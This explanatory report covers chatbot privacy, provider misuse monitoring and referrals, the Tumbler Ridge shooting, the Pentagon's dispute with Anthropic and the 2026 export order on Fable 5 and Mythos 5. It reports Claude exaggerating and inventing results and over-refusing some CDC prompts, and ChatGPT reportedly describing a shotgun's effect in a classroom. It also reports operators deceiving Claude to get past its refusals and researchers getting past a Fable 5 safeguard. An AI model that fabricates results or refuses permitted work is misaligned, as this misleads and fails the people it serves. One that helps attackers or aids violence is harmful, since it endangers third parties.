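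Other signs suggest that OpenAI can search its records broadly. In the copyright case, it looked for accounts linked to the publishers' list of websites. The publishers also accuse it of spending two years hiding tools that could search ChatGPT's answers for their articles, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A language model could search by meaning instead of exact words, and pick out everyone who seemed to be planning a protest or seeking an abortion.

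OpenAI requires police to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", which gives it grounds to refuse a request for everyone who typed a certain phrase. A judge could still order it to comply. Google's experience suggests that a technical barrier works better. Geofence warrants grew to more than a quarter of all U.S. warrants Google received, and stopped being useful only when Google changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them. OpenAI would find this harder to do because users expect to reopen old chats on any device.

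### Whether chats with an AI are privileged

Legal privilege lets people keep certain conversations out of court even when the other side has a good reason to want them. In July 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said conversations with a lawyer or therapist have this protection. "We haven't figured that out yet for when you talk to ChatGPT," he said, according to SOFX's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Used in Lawsuits, OpenAI CEO Warns* (2025).

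Judges have since begun to apply the existing rules. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive charged with fraud, used Claude to work through his possible defences and sent the results to his lawyers. The FBI found about 31 of these documents when it searched his home. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled that prosecutors could use them. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner could not expect confidentiality when Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to give data to the authorities. The separate protection for material prepared for a lawsuit did not apply either, because Heppner had acted without instructions from his lawyers.

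The same month, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT material of a woman who was suing her former employer. Because she was representing herself, her preparation for the case counted as protected work, and typing it into ChatGPT did not count as showing it to her opponent. The two rulings are consistent, since in both the protection depended on the user's role in a lawsuit and using an AI added no further protection. Someone who confides in ChatGPT about a marriage or an addiction does not have that role.

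Altman wants society to treat conversations with AI more like those with a doctor or lawyer. The best argument is that people already use chatbots for advice they cannot afford to buy. If they fear that a court will read their questions, some will not ask about suicidal thoughts or a violent partner. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 1996 when it recognised a privilege for psychotherapists in federal courts, though every state already had one by then.

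Unlike chatbots, therapists also have licences they can lose and, in many states, a duty to act when a patient threatens someone. A privilege for chatbot conversations would be hard to limit, because one conversation can move from a medical symptom to a tax return. A broad privilege would benefit OpenAI, which could have cited it against the publishers' demand for 20 million chats. Courts would lose useful evidence about what chatbots tell people, including in lawsuits against chatbot makers.

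A privilege limited to health and legal advice would avoid some of these problems, and judges could deny it to people who sought help with a crime, as they do with attorney-client privilege. But it would limit only what a court can demand or hear. The provider could still store the chats, scan them and, unless the law also forbade it, report them to the police. Deleting chats protects users more fully, but the May 2025 order suspended deletion for millions of people who had no part in the lawsuit.

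## Providers watching for misuse: a spying campaign stopped and a shooting not reported

AI providers also examine conversations without a court order, looking for people who use their models to commit crimes or plan violence. They can close an account, and sometimes they call the police. In September 2025, Anthropic detected and stopped a spying campaign against about thirty organisations this way. Three months earlier, OpenAI's monitoring had flagged a teenager who later killed eight people in Canada, but the company did not tell the police.

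### How misuse monitoring works

Monitoring starts with automated checks on the text and images that pass through the service. Providers use classifiers and hash-matching, which compares an image with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. OpenAI also uses blocklists and reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in steps), according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

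Providers also look for patterns in how accounts behave. Fifty new accounts that share a payment card and send nearly identical requests are suspicious even if each request looks harmless.

Providers can also study conversations in aggregate, as Anthropic does with Clio, a system it described in December 2024. A language model summarises each conversation without names or other identifying details, and the system groups similar summaries and discards groups that are too small. Staff then see descriptions of the remaining groups instead of individual chats. Clio once exposed a network of accounts mass-producing text to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. This method protects privacy better than reading chats, but it will rarely find one dangerous person, because it is designed to hide rare conversations.

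Trained staff review what the automated checks flag. At OpenAI they see the flagged content, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for closer investigation or ban the user, who can appeal. After a ban, OpenAI tries to close the user's other accounts and block new ones.

OpenAI refers a case to the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". *Helping people when they need it most*, an OpenAI post from August 2025, said the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police because ChatGPT conversations are so private. Anthropic also reports some users. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, a consultant's blog post (Brinsa, 2026), counts two reports to police within six weeks, one about a user who had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive, and notes that Anthropic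 has published no threshold for such reports.

American law permits these referrals because the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act also applies when a provider volunteers messages. Police can therefore receive chats without the warrant they would need to demand them.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic attributed the spying campaign, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The campaign targeted technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and the human operators stepped in at only a few decision points. Woodward and Rogoyski call it the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous cyberattack at scale outside a laboratory.

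Anthropic could see the accounts directing the work against all the targets, while each target could at best have noticed an intruder in its own network. Over ten days Anthropic traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no company would have had a record of its work against all the targets.

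But Anthropic found the campaign only after it was under way, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The operators had misled Claude about the purpose of the work, so its training to refuse harmful requests did not stop them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the company's safeguards "generally effective" but acknowledges that criminals keep looking for ways around them. Anthropic later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began work on earlier detection.

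The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is Anthropic's own estimate, and outsiders lack the logs to check it. Security researchers also complained that Anthropic published none of the technical traces that would help other companies look for the same attackers. The figure may make Claude sound more capable than it was. Claude exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check its work by hand.

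OpenAI has similarly used account investigations against propaganda. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how an inquiry into AI-generated social media posts led to a supposed Israeli think tank whose operators had concealed their Russian origins. Its website carried copied academic work and an index that flattered Russia. The campaign seems to have reached few people, so banning the accounts probably prevented little harm, but the investigation revealed far more about the operation than the posts alone would have.

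Monitoring suits cases like the spying campaign because much of the misuse happens on the provider's own service. Anthropic could watch what the hackers were doing instead of having to predict it, and closing their accounts interrupted the work. But a person planning a shooting may use a chatbot only to talk, and can carry out the attack without it.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

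On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot eight people dead in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. Six of the victims were children.

OpenAI's automated system flagged the mass shooting suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

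British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. The province alleges that the company's review team recommended reporting the account to the RCMP, but its leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested this allegation. If it is true, the people who had studied the account most closely thought it warranted a report, and the failure lay with the leaders who overruled them.

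After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. Banning someone without telling anyone else can leave the provider knowing less about them than before, because they may return under an identity it is not watching.

The public still knows little about what she wrote. OpenAI refused the province's request for the records. A few days after the lawsuit, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) described an article alleging that ChatGPT had told her in vivid terms how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. If the exchange is real and happened before the June ban, OpenAI's decision becomes much harder to defend.

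The lawsuit contends that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible, but eight months passed between the ban and the attack. The RCMP already knew of her, because officers had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, which were later returned to their owner. A report from OpenAI might have persuaded the police to act, or they might have filed it with the earlier warnings and done nothing more.

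### What changed after the shooting

OpenAI had begun loosening its criteria before the attack. It no longer expects a user to mention a target, a means and a time before it considers the danger imminent. Mental health experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new rules. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks of the automated system's thresholds.

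In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to apply the new standard to old cases by re-examining every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsidering whether to tell the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). The government also said it would have the Canadian AI Safety Institute examine the company's model, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*.

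In June, the federal government introduced Bill C-34, which would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reports that it would also set up crisis protocols for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence. British Columbia welcomed the bill but had wanted more, and in September its attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked for a change to the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026)).

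Victims and their families have sued OpenAI in California too. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of their claims, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, schools, mental health services and gun laws. Sharma replies that OpenAI made the decision not to report in the United States.

### Why most alarms are false

Very few users plan violence, so even an accurate classifier mostly flags people who do not. This complicates the case for having providers report many more people after Tumbler Ridge.

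Suppose a chatbot has one billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning violence. A classifier flags 90 per cent of the planners and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Human reviewers then uphold 90 per cent of the correct flags and 1 per cent of the false ones. These numbers are invented, and real classifiers may do better or worse.

| | Planning violence | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
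| Classifier flags | 900 | About 1,000,000 |
| Reviewers keep | 810 | About 10,000 |

The classifier is right about one in every 1,100 people it flags. Careful review improves this to about one in 13, but a company that reported everyone still flagged after review would send police to the homes of some 10,000 people who had planned nothing. It would also miss 190 of the 1,000 planners.

About forty people could read a million alarms in a year at five minutes each, so the cost of reviewers is not the main obstacle. But the false alarms that survive review are the hardest cases, such as a novelist drafting a murder or a frightened man describing violent thoughts he would never act on. Some people who really were planning an attack would also never have carried it out.

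Reviewers can make fewer false reports by being stricter. If they kept half of the true alarms and only one in 10,000 of the false ones, they would report 450 planners and 100 other people. Most reports would then be right, but 550 planners would go unreported. A provider that raises its threshold to protect innocent users will leave more cases like Van Rootselaar's unreported, unless it also makes its judgements more accurate.

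OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the authorities between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not disclose how many referrals led to arrests or charges. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but its figures cannot show how often it was right to make them. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to publishing error rates.

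Two known referrals show how much the outcome depends on what the police do next. In 2026 OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old Florida man who had described to ChatGPT how he would rape and kill his former girlfriend. According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *USA Today*, the police visited the woman and found that she had saved many of his threatening messages. He pleaded guilty to three charges in August and received eight years' probation. This is a strong case for monitoring because the chats led the police to a danger they could confirm independently from the messages she had saved.

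In Brazil, police arrested a farmer after OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to the Brazilian justice ministry. He was accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI supplied only the farmer's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. The Florida file also lacked the replies. Without them, a court cannot easily tell whether a user was making a plan, playing out a story or following the chatbot's lead.

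### When a company's search becomes the government's

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the US government, but not by private companies. If a company searches its customers' data for its own reasons and tells the police what it found, the police may generally look at the same material without a warrant. In the leading case, *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court let the agents repeat the employees' inspection because doing so revealed nothing new.

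A private search counts as a government search when the company acts as the government's agent. Judges ask how far the government encouraged or took part in the search, and whether the company had its own reasons for it. The government does not have to formally order the search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), government rules allowed railways to test workers for drugs but did not require it. The Supreme Court still treated the tests as government searches, because the government had removed legal obstacles to testing and claimed a right to the results.

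Courts have applied this to online services in cases about child abuse images. Federal law requires a provider that finds such images to report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. OpenAI made 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026, though several can concern the same user. But the law expressly does not require providers to look for the images. Several appeals courts have relied on that distinction to hold that a provider's scanning remains private action, because the provider has its own business reasons to keep the material off its service.

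In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), by contrast, Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, ruled that the centre counted as part of the government or its agent. He also ruled that it had gone further than AOL's search. AOL's filter had matched one image attached to an email, and an analyst at the centre then opened the email and three other attachments.

Judges disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that only a computer has examined. An appeals court in Cincinnati decided in 2020 that police could open images that Google's software had matched without a warrant, because a match made their content virtually certain. In 2021 an appeals court in San Francisco required a warrant in a similar case, since no Google employee had looked at the files. An appeals court in New York also required one in 2024, but it let prosecutors use the evidence because officers had acted in good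 faith.

These rulings matter more for prompts than for known images. A classifier's guess that someone is planning a murder is far less certain than a match with a known photograph, so police would have a weak case for reading a chat without a warrant if no reviewer had read it. If OpenAI's staff read ten messages and sent the FBI two months of messages, a court might let agents read only those ten without a warrant. The emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act would not settle whether agents could read the rest, because Congress cannot authorise a search that the Constitution forbids.

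A law that required providers to scan every prompt for signs of violence would be much harder to defend. The provider would be searching hundreds of millions of people on the government's instructions, without suspecting any of them. Courts allow some searches without suspicion when the purpose goes beyond ordinary policing, and they upheld the railway drug tests on that ground. But in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Supreme Court rejected a public hospital's programme of testing pregnant women for cocaine and giving the results to the police. The programme ultimately aimed to protect mothers and babies, but it used the police to do so. A duty to scan prompts and report users looks similar. If judges excluded the evidence it produced, guilty people could escape conviction.

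### Should companies have a duty to report?

A duty to report only what a company has already found avoids most of these constitutional problems. It would also take the decision to report away from a few executives, whose threshold currently varies by company and can change without public debate. If British Columbia's allegation is true, such a duty would have required OpenAI to act on its reviewers' advice.

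Canada has a close precedent in its law on child abuse images, which, like the American law, requires internet companies to report the images but not to search for them. A duty covering prompts would still have to satisfy the ban on unreasonable search in Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's effect on Charter rights, explains that a law may intrude on privacy no more than is reasonably necessary.

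A company can usually recognise an illegal image, but it has to guess whether a person will become violent. If the law punished it for every missed attacker but not for false reports, it would report almost anyone who mentioned violence. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford found in 2024 that American police were already struggling to pick out urgent cases from the many reports about child abuse images. A duty to report that depends on what the company knows could also encourage it to monitor less.

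A narrower duty would be easier to justify. It could require the company to send both sides of the relevant conversation once trained reviewers conclude that a user poses a credible threat to other people. Regulators could audit a sample of both the dismissed and the reported cases, which would show whether the threshold was too high or too low. However, this duty would not have helped in Tumbler Ridge if OpenAI is correct that its reviewers saw no credible threat.

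### What monitoring costs other users

Al-Sibai described, in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, how angrily people reacted when they learned that OpenAI was scanning chats and reporting some users. Their anger does not show that they changed what they typed. The best evidence that people change their behavior when watched comes from Wikipedia, where Penney found in 2016 that views of articles on terrorism fell by about a fifth after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. Those readers were reacting to secret government surveillance, so a company's safety checks may deter fewer people. But a ChatGPT user reveals much more than someone who opens an encyclopedia page. ChatGPT's growth doesn't show that users are undeterred, because they may keep using it while avoiding the questions they most need to ask.

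OpenAI now also refuses some lawful questions directly. In October 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would give teenagers less practical information about weapons. The limits apply even when a question "appears harmless" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*). A 16-year-old from a hunting family may have to look elsewhere for advice on handling a rifle. For users of any age, ChatGPT will be able to end chats that seem fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause accounts after several such chats (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push*).

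Mistakes can be hard to undo. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account, which held years of his email and photographs. OpenAI lets users appeal bans, but it decides the appeals itself.

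Monitoring set up for one purpose also tends to be used for others. In August 2025, OpenAI said it referred imminent threats to the police. By the following March, a minister was asking it to review a year of previously flagged cases under a looser standard. He had a good reason, and the company could consider his request because it keeps rule-breaking content with no stated time limit. Another government could request the same kind of search to find protesters rather than prevent school shootings. An American company's main legal protection against such a request is that it can refuse until the government obtains valid legal process.

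## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance uses

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. The government was Anthropic's customer and could have bought from another company. Instead it tried to cut Anthropic off from other customers as well, and Anthropic sued.

### From contract talks to a blacklist

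The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

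Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for the public and allowed, for example, offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited two uses, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes as "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". The ban on mass surveillance did not protect foreigners.

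In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. On 9 January 2026, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

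Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise the Pentagon would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The Act, passed in 1950, lets the president direct private production for national defence. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the label implied that Claude endangered national security and using the Act implied that Claude was essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

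At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

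### Why "lawful" leaves so much open

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal anyway, according to the radio station WFMD. If so, Anthropic's limit would have barely constrained the Pentagon. But American law has no general definition of mass surveillance, and agencies can buy a great deal of information about Americans without a warrant.

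Many phone apps pass their users' locations to advertising companies, and data brokers collect and resell this data. The *Carpenter* ruling limits what police can demand from phone companies without a warrant, but in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office that it did not think the ruling applied to data it bought. In a letter that Wyden published in January 2024, the NSA acknowledged that it bought records of Americans' internet traffic, which show connections but not content.

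In a report declassified in 2023, advisers to the director of national intelligence warned that the commercial data agencies were buying covered nearly everyone and included details that agencies could once have obtained only by targeting a particular person. The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2024 to stop agencies buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate did not pass it. The *Chatrie* decision of June 2026 strengthens the constitutional case against these purchases, though it concerned data that police had demanded from Google rather than bought.

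So far, a shortage of staff has protected people from surveillance almost as much as the law has. Brokers usually sell phone location data under a device number instead of a name. To identify the owner, an analyst can look up the address where the phone is kept overnight, find the residents in property records and compare them with social media accounts. If this takes half an hour, identifying 100,000 people who attended a protest would take one analyst about 25 years, so nobody would attempt it. Many copies of a language model could do it in days, and could also read each person's posts and summarise their politics. Every step might be lawful if the agency had bought the data. The model would also match some phones to the wrong people, and no one would check every match at that scale.

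Anthropic also said in the negotiations that, even without any such plan, Claude could end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

### The terms OpenAI accepted

Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, accepting "all lawful purposes" as the general rule. According to the excerpts OpenAI published, the contract also listed laws that already applied to intelligence work, such as the Fourth Amendment and FISA, and ruled out "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. Critics objected that this mostly restated existing law and so left purchased data available. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater".

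A few days later, OpenAI and the Pentagon added terms to their contract under which the Pentagon would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by deliberately tracking them with commercially acquired personal data. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, could not use the service without a further change to the contract.

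OpenAI's amended terms address commercial data more explicitly than Anthropic's short phrase about mass surveillance, but they cover only intentional surveillance. An analyst looking for a foreign agent could still end up tracking thousands of Americans and say that this was not the aim. The limits also depend on existing law, which the Pentagon's own lawyers are the first to interpret. On weapons, OpenAI's terms require human control only where law or Pentagon policy already does, and the Pentagon can change its policy.

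OpenAI may be better placed than Anthropic was to notice a violation. It said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safeguards and with security-cleared employees involved. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and its limits on military use were only written terms. But if OpenAI detected a breach, it would have to confront a customer that had just blacklisted its competitor.

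The Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI also makes its treatment of Anthropic harder to explain. If the Pentagon could accept a ban on tracking Americans with purchased data, it should have been able to accept a ban on mass surveillance. It may have treated the two companies differently because OpenAI's wording left the government to decide what the law permits, while Anthropic wanted a limit that applied whatever the law said.

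### The measures and their effect on other customers

The government acted against Anthropic under two supply-chain laws, in addition to the announcements by Trump and Hegseth. The law firm Jones Walker explains that challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic had to sue in both San Francisco and Washington.

| Measure | What it did | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
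| Defense Production Act | Would have forced Anthropic to supply Claude without its limits | Threatened but not used |
| Trump's order | Told all federal agencies to stop using Claude | Blocked in San Francisco |
| Hegseth's announcement | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Struck down in San Francisco |
| Designation under section 3252 | Excluded Anthropic from contracts for national security systems | Struck down in San Francisco |
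| Designation under section 4713 | Excluded Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain | Upheld in Washington; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Congress passed section 3252 in 2010 because it feared that hostile suppliers would plant malicious code in military systems. A designation under it does not stop a defence contractor from using Claude to write its marketing. *A statement from Dario Amodei* told customers that the Pentagon's letter applied only to their use of Claude "as a direct part of" their military contracts. But Hegseth's announcement was broader, and he did not withdraw it. The Pentagon can choose its contractors, so a company that ignored him risked losing its next contract without learning why.

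More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work on a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to weapons. Trade associations told the court that their members did not know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers, and reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Nobody can test the company's forecast, because an early court order prevented most of the damage.

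### What the courts decided

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. She wrote that nothing in the law supported the "Orwellian notion" of branding an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government, as quoted in National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*.

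The appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court decided only which side would suffer more while the case continued, and left open whether the designation was legal.

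In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government's justification was essentially a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version, but the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

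Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who had negotiated against Anthropic, wrote it instead. Nothing in the record showed that officials had considered milder measures. Lin cited Michael's friendly email of 4 March and the government's later interest in Anthropic's Mythos model as signs that officials did not fear sabotage. The government told the court that its concern about tampering applied whatever the contract said, which undermines another possible explanation for the email, that Michael thought a better contract would remove the danger.

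Four weeks later, the Washington court ruled the other way, two to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, rejected the claim of retaliation and found the designation reasonable. He cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

A model trained to avoid certain tasks may refuse at the wrong moment. This is a better argument than Michael's, because it does not depend on Anthropic doing anything. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. At the hearing in May, Katsas told the lawyers to set aside the "kill switch" and consider that the model was unpredictable, according to Axios' *Government doubles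 down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). But every large language model is unpredictable in this way, including those the Pentagon bought instead. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and the "very real prospect of new red lines".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing, as Whitford (2026) reported.

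The rulings may conflict partly because the two laws are worded differently. Section 3252 concerns sabotage by "an adversary", whereas section 4713 covers sabotage or manipulation by any person. That difference cannot explain why one court saw retaliation and the other did not. For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' Pentagon work, but other agencies can still use Claude, and contractors can use it for unrelated business.

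Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It warns in its petition that companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not answered by mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a weak basis for a forecast.

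### Who should set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Unlike a president, Anthropic's leaders do not answer to voters. A commander also cannot rely on a supplier that may object partway through an operation. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If his account is accurate, the offer was impractical and gave the Pentagon a good reason to look for another supplier.

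Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) defends the designation in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses" of a vital tool. But he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Anthropic had done both, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier. The argument from democratic control therefore justifies ending the contract, but not barring an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude in its accounts department.

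Civil liberties groups focus on the punishment of Anthropic. EFF argues that the measures were a warning to other companies to obey or face the same treatment, and suspects that the export controls imposed on Anthropic's models in June may have been further punishment. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) also supported Anthropic, as did employees of OpenAI and Google in a personal capacity. Legal commentators have questioned how far judges should trust the Pentagon's reasons. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* argues that courts should defer to genuine security expertise but not to security claims that disguise another motive. On that view, Michael's memo deserved little deference because its main technical claim was wrong.

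Even a complete victory for Anthropic would do little to protect Americans from surveillance, because the Pentagon could turn to other vendors. Hegseth had told Amodei that many of them had never raised such concerns. A contract clause lasts only until the next negotiation, and the people whose data an agency buys cannot enforce it. Congress could instead restrict the data purchases, which would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used and leave the decision with elected officials.

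## The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

The Pentagon's supply chain designations affected Anthropic's work for the US military and its contractors. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department went much further, ordering the company to withhold its two newest models from every foreigner unless it obtained a licence. In response, Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. It restored them on 1 July after promising, among other things, to report malicious activity to the government.

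### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its invitation-only programme for organisations that defend computer systems. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through the programme. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its classifiers block requests that might help a hacker and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8.

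Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). On Friday 12 June, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model. The company received the government's order at 5:21 that afternoon, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

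The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order took effect immediately. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users while keeping its other models running.

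On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex to his new letter, while Fable 5 remained offline. Anthropic described these organisations as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

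Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. It started with its own platforms and promised that access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds would follow as quickly as possible.

### The dispute over the evidence

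The administration and Anthropic agree that a tester got past a safeguard, but they disagree about how much danger this created and how the company responded.

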